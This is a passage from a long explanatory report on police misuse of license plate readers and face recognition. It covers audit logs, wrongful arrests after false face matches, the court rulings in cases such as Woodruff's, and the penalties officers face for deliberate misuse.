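The drop-down menu may even have made review harder, as TechSpot suggests, by replacing suspicious entries that stand out, such as "LMAO", with ordinary ones. EFF makes a similar point about software that blocks searches based on their stated purpose, since an officer can get around it by entering "investigation" or a false reason.

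Flock is making case numbers compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that each search will need a code from the police records system that ties it to a specific case. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, sets an end-of-year deadline and says that officers can skip the code in an emergency, but that the department's administrator will see a flag each time. The ACLU objects that requiring a reason has already failed once. I think that's only half right as an argument against case numbers, because a reviewer can verify a case number but not an entry like "idk".

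Labor limits how many searches a department can check. At five minutes each, 115,000 searches would take one person about five years. A random 1% would take about two and a half weeks, which a large department can manage. A sensible department would use software to flag repeated targets and unusual search volumes, then check the case files for every flagged search and a small random sample of the rest.

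### What system-wide audits have found

Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that Atlanta's mayor ordered an audit of all 115,578 Flock searches the city's police department had run so far that year. The audit took about a month and flagged 79 searches, though the city stressed that a flag doesn't necessarily mean an officer broke a rule. In November, 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported the department's conclusion that 99.93% of searches were within policy and training.

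That percentage is the share of searches that the audit didn't flag, so its accuracy depends on how searches were flagged, which neither account describes. Reviewing each search for even one minute would have taken eleven people a month of full-time work. Reviewers probably relied on software for most of the log, in which case "within policy" means that the software detected nothing unusual about the search. The 79 flagged searches were still unresolved in November. In September the police chief had expected to finish investigating them within 60 days, and in November the department was still giving an estimate of 60 days.

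Percentages of searches also make misuse look rarer than it is. The Sharonville lieutenant's 29 searches would be 0.025% of Atlanta's log. The 79 flagged searches could belong to 79 officers or to two, and the department would report the same 99.93%. The number of officers involved would be more informative to the public.

Smaller agencies have mostly made news for catching officers who misused Flock cameras. *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (The Citizen, 2026) includes a Georgia department's statement on its internal audit. Kantra reports that the sheriff in Bibb County, Georgia, credited Audit Assistance with uncovering three deputies who allegedly tracked people they had been involved with. *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas department that began its audit after residents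 raised concerns. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) connects the wave of allegations in Georgia to the new software. One sheriff whose audit ended in firings said that "as a company, Flock failed from the beginning", but he also blamed his own profession (CBS News, *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*, 2026).

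EFF collects logs from many agencies, so it has looked at far more searches than any single department. Its reviews are mainly about official use that goes too far, and less about officers stalking former partners. Techdirt reports that one review, covering June 2024 to October 2025, found more than 80 agencies using stereotyped terms for Romani people in hundreds of searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found searches whose only stated reason was "protest", but notes that some of them may have concerned real crimes. After analyzing millions of searches, EFF concluded in 2026 that the lack of a warrant requirement had led agencies to use license plate cameras well beyond specific investigations.

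EFF campaigns for a warrant requirement and publishes the striking examples, so they don't show how common such searches are. But its reviews also cover searches that department policy allows and perhaps shouldn't. Departments' own audits tend to leave these out, because an audit that only checks whether officers followed policy won't find fault with them.

Some federal agencies had no log to review. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used face search systems owned by states, cities or companies in criminal investigations, and 13 of those didn't know which outside systems their employees were using. One agency told the GAO that its employees didn't use such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.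 The GAO recommended that the 13 agencies start tracking this use. In a 2023 report, the GAO found that staff at seven agencies had run about 60,000 searches before their agencies required any training in face recognition. The Department of Homeland Security adopted a department-wide policy on the technology the month that report came out.

### The Detroit audit

The audit Detroit agreed to in the Williams settlement looked at the arrests that followed face searches, so it could find careless reliance on the results, which an audit of searches alone would mostly miss. The police department's Civil Rights Division had 180 days to go through a log of face search requests beginning in February 2017 and find every case up to August 2023 in which a lead came before an arrest or a warrant. For each case, auditors had to establish whether police had held a lineup, whether they had a separate reason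 for the arrest, such as an outstanding warrant, and what independent evidence supported the arrest.

The audit's results don't appear to be public. In 2026, a police spokesperson confirmed to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that the department had finished the audit, but the spokesperson couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* includes the settlement but no audit report, though its list of court filings is incomplete. The settlement required a written audit log and notices to prosecutors about unsupported arrests, but not publication. Williams's lawyers can ask the court to enforce the agreement until June 2028, so they may be able to find out more than the public can.

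The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often face searches have led to an arrest or conviction. This is odd, because the first step of the audit was to identify the arrests that followed a lead. Perhaps the press office didn't know what data the auditors had, or was thinking of more recent years. A more troubling possibility is that the audit never produced a list of those arrests.

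Future audits in Detroit should be much easier. Police ran 28 face searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of the nine produced a lead. With so few searches, a reviewer can read every file instead of a sample.

### Where the logs fall short

Audit logs show which account was used, but not who used it. Detroit forbids employees to share passwords, and in August 2026 Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory, which requires a second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone. This should stop people from using a password without the owner's knowledge, but the owner can still choose to share the code.

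Logs also show who ran a search and not who wanted it. In the Columbia protest case, the Clearview search was the fire marshal's, so a review of the detective's own searches would have found nothing. The same happens between agencies. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* (2026) reports that San Francisco's own audit turned up searches run for outsiders. Detroit's police can send face searches to the Michigan State Police, which keeps its own records. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many such requests Detroit had made since 2020, the records came with a price tag of $1,000. (Detroit says that it includes these searches in its reports to its oversight board.)

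Shared camera networks make misuse harder to detect from audit logs. The Johnson County, Texas, search reached 6,809 networks, and any of the agencies in them could in principle have objected. But none could open the case file, and each probably assumed that the searching agency was checking its own officers.

Vendors control much of what anyone can review. Flock says its customers own their data, but the company decides which fields the log has and what counts as abnormal. Of the roughly 7,000 agencies that use Flock, more than 1,500 have published a "transparency portal", a web page with their policy and search activity. When the customer is an individual officer, as with the Clearview trial accounts in Dallas, the department may have no log.

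An audit log also helps only if somebody acts on it, and sometimes that person is the offender. In some towns the police chief is the Flock administrator, who receives the flags, and Marci Bakely's ex-boyfriend was a chief. Langley told reporters he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or for supervision by an outside police force. A simpler fix would be to send flags about an administrator's own searches to someone outside the department.

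Many departments didn't check their audit logs. Audit Assistance was optional for its first few months, and by August 2026 only about a third of agencies had turned it on. Langley said the company had held off on making it compulsory because it expected local officials to do so, and they hadn't.

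## Who is at fault when a false face match leads to an arrest?

Most of the face searches behind wrongful arrests would pass an audit, because an authorized employee ran them to solve a real crime. The mistakes come when people decide what the result means. Several people usually share that decision, so determining who was at fault means examining what each of them knew. Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit is the best case to examine, because the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the whole sequence of events in its August 2025 ruling on her lawsuit.

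### From 73 candidates to one arrest

On January 29, 2023, a Detroit man called 911 and said someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know, who seemed to have helped the robber. When he learned that a woman had handed in his stolen phone at a gas station, he told the detective on the case. The detective watched the station's video, thought the woman fit his description, and asked the department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face search.

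An examiner ran the search on February 2. The probe image was a screenshot from a security camera, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, and the examiner picked Woodruff. He could have rejected the image as too poor, or rejected all 73 faces. Nothing in the court record explains how he chose Woodruff. The detective's lawyers pointed to the examiner's FBI-sponsored training, but Judge Judith Levy noted that even their own expert didn't describe the examiner's method.

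A crime analyst then reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it, but the record doesn't describe how they did this either. If they only compared the probe image with Woodruff's photo, they were checking whether two faces looked alike, which was already likely because the software selects similar faces. A much better check would have been to have a reviewer choose from all 73 photos without knowing the examiner's choice, and see whether they picked the same one.

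Police got a better lead that same day. The victim now gave the woman's name as Trinidad. Officers also found the stolen car, arrested the man driving it and showed him a picture of her. He called her Trinidad too, and said that they were Facebook friends. Police could have tried to find her through his Facebook friends, without a face search. Levy doesn't mention anyone doing this, though she was answering Woodruff's arguments and may have left things out. Somebody could at least have asked why two men who had met the suspect knew her by a name other than Porcha Woodruff.

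On February 3, a second detective prepared a photo lineup. Woodruff's picture was an eight-year-old mug shot from 2015, not the photo the search had returned. The victim picked her and said he had spent several hours with the woman. The lead detective asked whether he was sure, and he said yes. A recent photo might have changed his answer, but it might not have, since Woodruff was in the lineup because she resembled the woman in the video.

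The lead detective then read Woodruff's criminal history, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. The detective had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. She wrote the warrant request on February 4 without mentioning the discrepancy, and she didn't go to see Woodruff, whose lawyer later said the house was a fifteen-minute drive away. A visit would have settled the question, because the victim had described a slim woman and Woodruff was eight months pregnant.

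A police captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed the warrant. Any of them could have asked what connected Woodruff to the crime apart from her face. But they were presumably relying on the detective's written account, which said a victim had identified the suspect, and that doesn't look like a weak case.

Officers from a fugitive team arrested Woodruff on February 16. The detective testified that as soon as she saw Woodruff, she knew they had the wrong person. She called a superior, who told her not to press Woodruff too hard and to establish her alibi. She also told the magistrate at the arraignment, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff got out that evening and went to the hospital with contractions. The charges stayed in place for another 19 days.

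On February 18, the detective applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records, stating that she had probable cause to believe they would provide evidence, even though she had already told the prosecutor that Woodruff wasn't the suspect. The application mentioned neither the pregnancy nor the tattoo, and a judge signed it four days later. Police never carried out the search, so the warrant did little further harm, but the episode suggests that a judge's signature is a weak check on an application that leaves out the main facts.

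Eight people handled the match before the arrest, counting the second detective and the magistrate. Most saw only one piece of the case and could assume somebody else had checked the rest. The lead detective was the exception, since she had the video, the criminal history and the name Trinidad.

### Why the detective won

By the time Levy ruled, the lead detective was the only defendant left because the two sides had agreed to drop the city. Woodruff couldn't realistically have sued the magistrate or the prosecutor, since US law generally gives both complete immunity for decisions like these.

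Police need probable cause for an arrest, which means more than suspicion but much less than proof. A warrant approved by a magistrate is ordinarily a complete defense to a claim of false arrest. In the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Michigan, a plaintiff can defeat that defense by showing that the officer put falsehoods in the warrant application or left facts out of it, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The defense fails only if the application no longer shows probable cause once the court deletes the false statements and adds the missing facts.

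The detective argued that she wasn't liable because she hadn't made the arrest herself. Levy rejected this because the detective had led the investigation and written the warrant application. But Woodruff still had to show that the detective had deliberately or recklessly left out information, and Levy found no such omissions.

Woodruff's best argument was about the tattoo. Levy decided that it wasn't material, because the criminal history gave neither its size nor its exact position, and it could have faded or been out of the camera's view. She added that leaving it out may have been negligent, but negligence isn't enough for liability. The tattoo was a large rose, but the detective learned that only when she met Woodruff. There was no evidence that the detective knew the lineup photo was eight years old, and she didn't know about the pregnancy.

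Woodruff's lawyer also argued that a little more investigation would have cleared her. Most people would probably put the complaint that way, but the law gives it little weight. A court judges whether a warrant showed probable cause from what the application contains, so it does not consider work the officer never did. The lawyer quoted a line originally from a case in which an officer was denied immunity, but Levy pointed out that the officer in that case had known about "plainly exculpatory evidence" and ignored it.

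The law treats concealing a fact much more severely than failing to look for it. The detective would probably have been liable if she had visited Woodruff, seen that she was pregnant and left that out of the warrant application, but she avoided liability because she never went. There is a case for this rule, since almost every investigation leaves some lead unpursued, and officers might make very few arrests if they were liable for each one. But it makes damages suits a poor tool against careless reliance on face matches, where the typical fault is failing to make a check.

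Levy didn't decide whether face recognition had undermined the warrant. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief that it had, because a face search picks people who look like the culprit, which makes a false match likely to stand out in a lineup. Levy suggested that the ACLU's points about the technology's limits were compelling, but Woodruff's side told her that it wasn't adopting the argument, and courts don't normally rule on points that neither party makes.

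Even a win on that point might not have helped. In a footnote, Levy wrote that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. That usually requires an earlier case with similar facts, and nobody had cited one to her about relying on face recognition. When a court leaves the question open, the next plaintiff has no precedent to cite either.

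Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* quotes Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, as shocked by the decision. Land said that Detroit had offered to settle beforehand and that he planned to appeal. No appellate ruling seems to have followed, because an April 2026 brief from the national association of criminal defense lawyers (NACDL, 2026) cites Levy's decision without noting a later ruling, which lawyers would normally do if there were one.

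### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026, by contrast, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss the suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for check fraud. Meredith held that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, did not have qualified immunity at this stage. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

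Osorio claims that Kilmer had only the match. In Woodruff's case, the Detroit detective also had a victim who had met the culprit and picked Woodruff from a lineup. This difference matters because courts usually accept a victim's identification as probable cause unless the police have reason to doubt it.

The stage of the case matters just as much. Woodruff lost on summary judgment, after both sides had exchanged documents and taken testimony, when a plaintiff needs evidence that could persuade a jury. Kilmer asked the judge to end the case near the start, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. So Meredith decided only that Osorio should win if things happened as Osorio describes. If it turns out that Kilmer did more to check the match, Kilmer can raise immunity again.

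The two judges also seem to have looked for different things in deciding whether the law was clear. Levy wanted an earlier case about relying on face recognition. A judge could instead apply the broader rules that police may not arrest someone without real evidence or mislead a magistrate about their evidence. Those rules are decades old and don't depend on the technology. An officer who arrested a man on an unsupported anonymous tip couldn't defend himself by saying that no court had yet ruled on tips sent by that app. Immunity cases often depend on how broadly the judge describes the right, and the broader description seems more sensible here, because otherwise officers get a new period of immunity with each new tool.

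Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so a ruling by its appeals court would bind judges in both states. Until then, Meredith's decision does not bind other judges. But Levy quotes a rule in a footnote that decisions by courts in the circuit can help show that a right is clearly established, so future plaintiffs there now have a case to cite.

Hiding a face search from a judge can also damage a prosecution. According to the ACLU of Ohio, after a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police sent convenience store video to a state intelligence group, which ran a face search with Clearview AI that pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert* adds that the detective told the judge there had been an "identification" and obtained a search warrant without disclosing the face search. The trial judge threw out the evidence found with that warrant. Prosecutors appealed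 in January 2025, and briefs were still being filed in April 2026.

Tolbert's case differs from the others because nobody has established that the match was wrong. If he was the killer, the detective's omission could cause the state to lose its case against him. That gives prosecutors a strong reason to insist on disclosure, though the detective faces no personal penalty.

### Evidence that police skipped

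Detroit police are known to have made two false arrests before Woodruff's, each after a false face match and a photo lineup. They arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 and held him for three days, and they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours. The witness who picked Williams's photo had seen the thief only on the store's video, so the lineup repeated the face search's comparison of a photo with the video.

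Both men sued Detective Donald Bussa. Williams's *First Amended Complaint* quotes James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, who told the city's police board that Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy" investigative work. Craig's criticism supports the view that individual conduct matters. The second arrest, which led to the city's $300,000 settlement with Williams, came only six months after the first. That raises the question of whether anyone examined the first arrest when the charges collapsed.

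Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida has the longest list of skipped evidence, though these are still allegations. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to get a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his cell phone to photograph the security video on a computer screen. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, probably using those photos. The sergeant then reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features."

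A 93% match is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, though it sounds like one. According to Dillon, the sergeant gave no warning about this and didn't say how many other people the search had returned. The figure went into the lead officer's notes and, months later, into the warrant application.

Dillon says that the lead officer had all of these to work with:

- The restaurant manager described the suspect as a regular customer, so older video might have shown him more clearly.
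- The suspect collected food without ordering at the counter. He had probably ordered by phone, which would have left an account, a payment method or a phone number.
- The girl had spoken with the man, but nobody ever showed her a photo.
- Dillon told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose.
- A search of license plate readers found neither of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

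The plate search proves little by itself, because plate readers don't cover every road and Dillon could have taken another car. The manager's evidence is much harder to dismiss. She picked Dillon's photo and said she was "100% percent sure", but she also said that the suspect was a regular, and a man who lived 300 miles away could hardly have been one. The officer relied on the part of her evidence that fitted the match. The manager also hadn't watched the man approach the girl, because she was busy working.

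The case file had no new entries for six months after January 2024. The officer requested the warrant on July 31, and a judge signed it the next day. Dillon says the application omitted his denial and the plate search. If that's true, his case fits the test Woodruff failed much better than hers did, because this officer knew about the evidence and left it out. The general principle comes from *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, so it applies in Florida too.

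The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) states that the officer became a corporal in December 2024, about four months after Dillon's arrest. The sergeant who ran the search is also a defendant. That is unusual, since the detective was the only defendant left by the end of Woodruff's case.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was involved in several other cases. In 2015, its detectives used a poor photo to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the seller in a $50 crack cocaine deal. The software had expressed low confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photo and criminal history as the likely culprit. Lynch maintains that the match was false, and he never got the information he wanted to challenge it. In a later auto theft case that also involved a photo lineup, the office had Jalil Richardson brought from Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent nearly three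 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Payne describes a 38-year-old father, identified as Nick, who had to live apart from his daughter under a court order after a botched investigation by the same office.

Lynch's case shouldn't count as a confirmed error. But the office had a public dispute about a weak match in 2015 and, if Dillon is right, was sending out an unqualified "93% match" eight years later, so one careless sergeant can't explain the whole period.

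Some of the longest detentions followed arrests made in another state by officers who knew nothing about the case. Georgia police arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. He spent nearly a week in jail, and the Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to settle his suit, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match. Its police had asked for the arrest of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. In both cases, asking whether the suspect had ever been to the place where the crime occurred would have been a good first step.

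The ACLU of Florida counted fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches by June 2026. It says Lipps's arrest followed the same pattern as the rest, in which police treated the match as nearly certain, got somebody to confirm it by eye and made no serious independent check. In more than half of the fifteen, a witness picked the false match from a photo lineup. In others, an officer confirmed it, as happened to Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail in New Jersey although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have verified.

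The count of fifteen is certainly too low, because the cases that get noticed are those of people who can prove where they were and get their charges dropped. The count also doesn't give an error rate. Florida's shared face search system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody has published how many lead to arrests.

Public accounts of these arrests rarely mention discipline. They mostly describe settlements, dropped charges and new rules. The clearest career change they report for any officer is the promotion in Dillon's case. Departments don't always publish sanctions, so some officers may have been disciplined privately.

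### How well people judge face matches

Almost every police policy assumes that a trained person will catch the software's mistakes. Experiments give some reason to doubt this.

The ACLU's brief in Woodruff's case cites *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by the psychologist David White and colleagues. This is the passport photo experiment in which professional examiners scored about 70%. Student volunteers did worse, making errors on more than half of the candidate lists of adults and more than 60% of the lists of children. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work did no better than the students.

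The result for passport officers may be more troubling than the examiners' errors, because it suggests that people don't become good at the job just by doing it every day. Passport officers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. A police examiner is in a similar position unless somebody reports back when a case fails.

An experimental error rate doesn't translate directly into wrongful arrests. Some of the errors were failures to spot the right person, which can let a culprit go free but don't put an innocent person in jail. A police examiner can also take more time and reject every candidate. But passport photos are well lit and show people facing the camera, while Detroit's examiner had an image of a woman in a hat and Jacksonville's sergeant allegedly had a photo of a screen. People would probably not do better with images like those.

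Other experiments have looked at how much people defer to an answer they are given. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label with a computer's or another person's supposed judgment of whether the two photos showed the same person, while others saw no label. The label shifted ratings by about a full step on the scale, whether it was attributed to a computer or a human. Labels did not change how well people could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they made people more likely to accept the judgment they were shown.

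In Detroit's chain of approvals, the analyst and the manager apparently knew that the examiner had chosen Woodruff, so their reviews weren't blind. Suppose that each reviewer, working alone, would accept a convincing look-alike 30% of the time, an illustrative rate that the experiments didn't measure. If three people judge independently, the probability that all three accept the look-alike is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is 2.7%, or about one in 37. If the second and third simply go along with the first, the probability stays at 30% and their approvals add no protection.

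The volunteers in these studies weren't police officers trying to solve a case, and their decisions couldn't send anyone to jail. A detective might be more careful because of the stakes, or less careful because he wants to catch someone who approached a child and the software has just given him a name. Dillon recalls the officer saying twice that he was convinced.

A lineup goes wrong in a similar way, and it's possible to see how much. Let *h* be the chance that a witness picks the suspect if he is the culprit, and *f* the chance that the witness picks him if he's innocent. After a pick, the odds that the suspect is the culprit are

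odds after = odds before × (h / f)

Suppose a witness has a 50% chance of picking a guilty suspect from a lineup. The chance of picking an ordinary innocent suspect might be 5% in a well-made lineup of six, since the witness has no special reason to choose him. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by ten. But a false match from a face search looks like the culprit, and the other five people usually look less like the culprit, because police choose them to resemble the suspect. If that raises the chance of picking an innocent suspect to 30%, a pick multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

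| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, ordinary suspect | After a pick, face search look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 91% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The more a wrongly matched person looks like the culprit, the less a witness's identification proves, however sure the witness is. A detective or magistrate who hasn't thought about this will treat both columns as the same evidence. Detroit and Indiana have since barred arrests based only on a face match and a lineup.

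### Carelessness or predictable error

The experiments show that even good examiners sometimes choose the wrong face, so it is hard to blame an examiner for that mistake alone. The threat of discipline won't make examiners better at matching faces. An examiner can still be at fault for how he handles the job, for example if he accepts an unusable image or passes on a score as though it were a probability. The Jacksonville sergeant's alleged "93% match" email would be a fault of this kind. He could have added a sentence saying that the result was only a lead, as his own office's policy already recognized.

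A detective is more at fault for a false arrest if the error was predictable. Osorio says Kilmer's department had warned him that a match is only a lead, and an officer who has been warned can't say that a false match surprised him.

However, a warning is of little use without instructions on how to follow it. Jacksonville Beach had a written rule that matches were strictly leads. According to Dillon, the rule didn't specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant, how to run a lineup after a face search, or whether a supervisor had to review the case. An officer there could believe he had followed the rule because he had "confirmed" a lead with a lineup. Detroit police also apparently accepted arrests based on a lead and a lineup when they arrested Woodruff, and the department banned the practice only afterwards.

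One way to separate the two kinds of fault is to ask whether another competent officer with the same information and rules would probably have done the same thing. In Woodruff's case the answer is mostly yes. A captain and a prosecutor approved the request, and the victim's identification would have satisfied many detectives. The lead detective ignored the tattoo and the name Trinidad, and it seems fair to call that negligent. But most of the fault lies in a procedure that let a lineup count as independent evidence.

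If Dillon's account holds up, most officers would have acted differently in his case. Most would have noticed that someone living 300 miles away was unlikely to be a regular customer at a hamburger restaurant, and few would have left a suspect's denial and a negative plate search out of a warrant application. The department's vague policy explains why nobody caught these errors, but it doesn't excuse them. Fault in Osorio's case depends on whether Florence detectives commonly made arrests on a match alone, which is not yet public. If they did, Kilmer's supervisors are as much at fault as he is.

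The test is weak when a whole department is careless, because any one officer then looks typical and gets off. The blame then moves to the people who trained and supervised the officers, and it grows each time they learn of another error. Williams's arrest became national news in June 2020, more than two and a half years before Detroit police arrested Woodruff. The detective who led the Woodruff investigation could say that she had followed the department's procedure, but her superiors had already seen that procedure put an innocent man in jail.

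Federal damages suits don't cover the ordinary negligence that Levy described and could do nothing about, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue it. An employer can respond with retraining, a reprimand or removal from investigations, without having to prove that the officer lied. These would have been proportionate responses to the detective leaving out the tattoo, and they'd be far more likely if departments reviewed every false face match.

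## What penalties can an employee face for deliberate misuse?

A police officer who looks up an ex-girlfriend knows he shouldn't, so the misuse is deliberate. His employer can dismiss him, a state board can revoke his license, a prosecutor can charge him, and the woman can sue. But each of them has to prove something different, and officers sometimes avoid penalties for reasons that have little to do with what they did.

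### Losing the job

The employer has the least to prove, because it only has to show that the officer ran the search without a work reason. The search doesn't have to be a crime or hurt anyone. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August 2026 over alleged abuse of Flock cameras, according to ABC News. Sarasota News Leader's *Officer with Sarasota Police fired, arrested after internal investigation* (2026) reports that the Florida city fired an officer before the investigations were finished, over 358 searches for one license plate.

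Officers can contest these decisions. Orange City, Florida, accused an officer of tracking his girlfriend with license plate readers and notified him that it intended to fire him. He had three days to appeal, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida police officer allegedly stalked woman's travels using license plate readers*. Many departments also let an officer appeal to an arbitrator whom the officer or the police union helps choose. Rushin (2019), in *Police Disciplinary Appeals*, found that most jurisdictions let arbitrators reconsider both the facts and the law, and that departments often close the hearings to the public.

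Arbitrators often side with disciplined police officers, at least in part. *Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) examined 624 awards from 2006 to 2020 and found that arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 52% of them. When a department had fired an officer, arbitrators ordered reinstatement 46% of the time. Two older studies by Mark Iris, on Chicago and Houston, found a rate of nearly 50%, according to Civil Beat's *Police arbitration decisions are raising concerns throughout the country* (2021).

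The police may not be unusual in this. Dolan Consulting Group cites a 1995 study of 994 discipline cases from across the public sector, in which arbitrators fully upheld only about half of the employers' decisions. A rate near one half may also reflect which cases reach an arbitrator. Unions don't usually pay for hopeless appeals, and cities tend to settle the ones they expect to lose, so the remaining cases tend to be close. The 52% figure also covers only arbitrated cases. If a department punished 100 officers and 20 went to arbitration, about ten of the 100 would end up with a lighter penalty.

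An officer accused of private searches can rarely deny running them, because the log shows his login. He is more likely to argue that the penalty is too harsh. Rushin found that when arbitrators reduced discipline, they mostly did so because it was out of proportion to the offense or because other officers had received less for something similar. A department that once gave a two-day suspension for dozens of private searches will therefore find it harder to fire the next officer who does the same. Detroit's rule is that any breach of its face search policy means dismissal, but an arbitrator could find that too harsh for a minor breach.

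An officer can also resign before anyone reaches a decision, as the one in Evansville did. The employer can then no longer suspend or otherwise discipline the officer, and may see little point in finishing the inquiry. Florida Bulldog (2024) describes a case outside policing, in the ethics bureau of Florida's attorney general. The bureau's head asked a legal assistant to sign a request for records from the state's driver database, and the assistant didn't recognize the name on the form from any of the bureau's cases. A week later the inspector general was investigating. The bureau's head quit during the inquiry, but the inspector general still produced a report.

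The public may not learn the result of a completed disciplinary process. New Zealand's police watchdog, the Independent Police Conduct Authority (IPCA), oversaw the case of an officer who looked up the address of someone's ex-partner. According to the IPCA's *Officer inappropriately accessed Police database for personal reasons* (2025), a complaint led to an audit, which found more searches made off duty, and the officer admitted having no work reason for the first ones. The police then carried out an "employment process". The IPCA agreed with the outcome but didn't publish it.

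### Losing the license or the ability to testify

In nearly every US state, a standards board licenses police officers and can revoke their licenses, which is usually called decertification. Decertification matters more than dismissal because a fired officer who keeps the license can apply to another department. In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), the law professors Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport found that in an average year just under 1,100 officers working in Florida, about 3% of the state's force, had previously been fired from a police job there.

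The grounds for revoking an officer's license vary by state. Some boards can act only after a criminal conviction or for a short list of offenses, while others can revoke a license for poor moral character. An officer who runs searches for personal reasons and resigns quietly may never come before a board with narrow powers, and even a board with broad powers needs someone to report him.

An officer decertified in one state can also be hired in another if that state doesn't check. An association of state standards boards runs the National Decertification Index so that states can check, but states contribute to it voluntarily, and it covers only officers against whom a state has acted. The federal government opened a misconduct database for its own officers in December 2023. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and the Justice Department shut the database down.

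England and Wales have closed part of this gap. Since December 2017, police forces there have been able to continue gross misconduct cases against officers who resign or retire. An officer the force would have dismissed goes on a barred list, which keeps him out of every force in the two countries. A similar rule in Indiana would have let the Evansville commission decide the case after the resignation.

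Most other employees with access to AI tools have no equivalent license. A city can't report the civilian analyst who runs its cameras to a licensing board, as a hospital can with a nurse.

Prosecutors can also sanction police officers. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later cases, prosecutors must give the defense any evidence that could discredit a prosecution witness, including an officer. Many prosecutors therefore keep a "Brady List" of officers with credibility problems. An officer on the list can still work, but defense lawyers will use the listing against him whenever he testifies, which makes him much less useful as an investigator.

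A Jacksonville deputy relied on a face match in a child sex sting and arrested Nick, the innocent father in Payne's account, but she is not on the list of unreliable officers. A spokesman for the state attorney told Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, that officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". Leaving her off is consistent with those criteria because she hadn't lied. But if she arrests someone else after a face search, that person's lawyer would want to know about Nick's arrest.

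By the same reasoning, officers who deliberately misuse a search tool belong on the list even if nobody charges them. Many had to enter a reason for each search, and an officer who enters a real case number to look up a girlfriend has lied in an official record. Prosecutors can list him only if they know about the misuse, and an employer that accepted a quiet resignation may not have told them. Prosecutors may also choose not to list him, and he then avoids being flagged as a witness, as WGCU's *Brady List* (2026) explains. Florida's lists are at least easy to check, since reporters got them free with a records request. Officers have good reason to fight a listing, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) includes an act on a process for reviewing listings.

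### Van Buren v. United States

The main federal decision on this kind of misuse, the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), also concerned a license plate. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then used him to see how far Van Buren would go. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to search for a plate that supposedly belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club, saying he wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol car with his own login, and the search returned an entry the FBI had invented.

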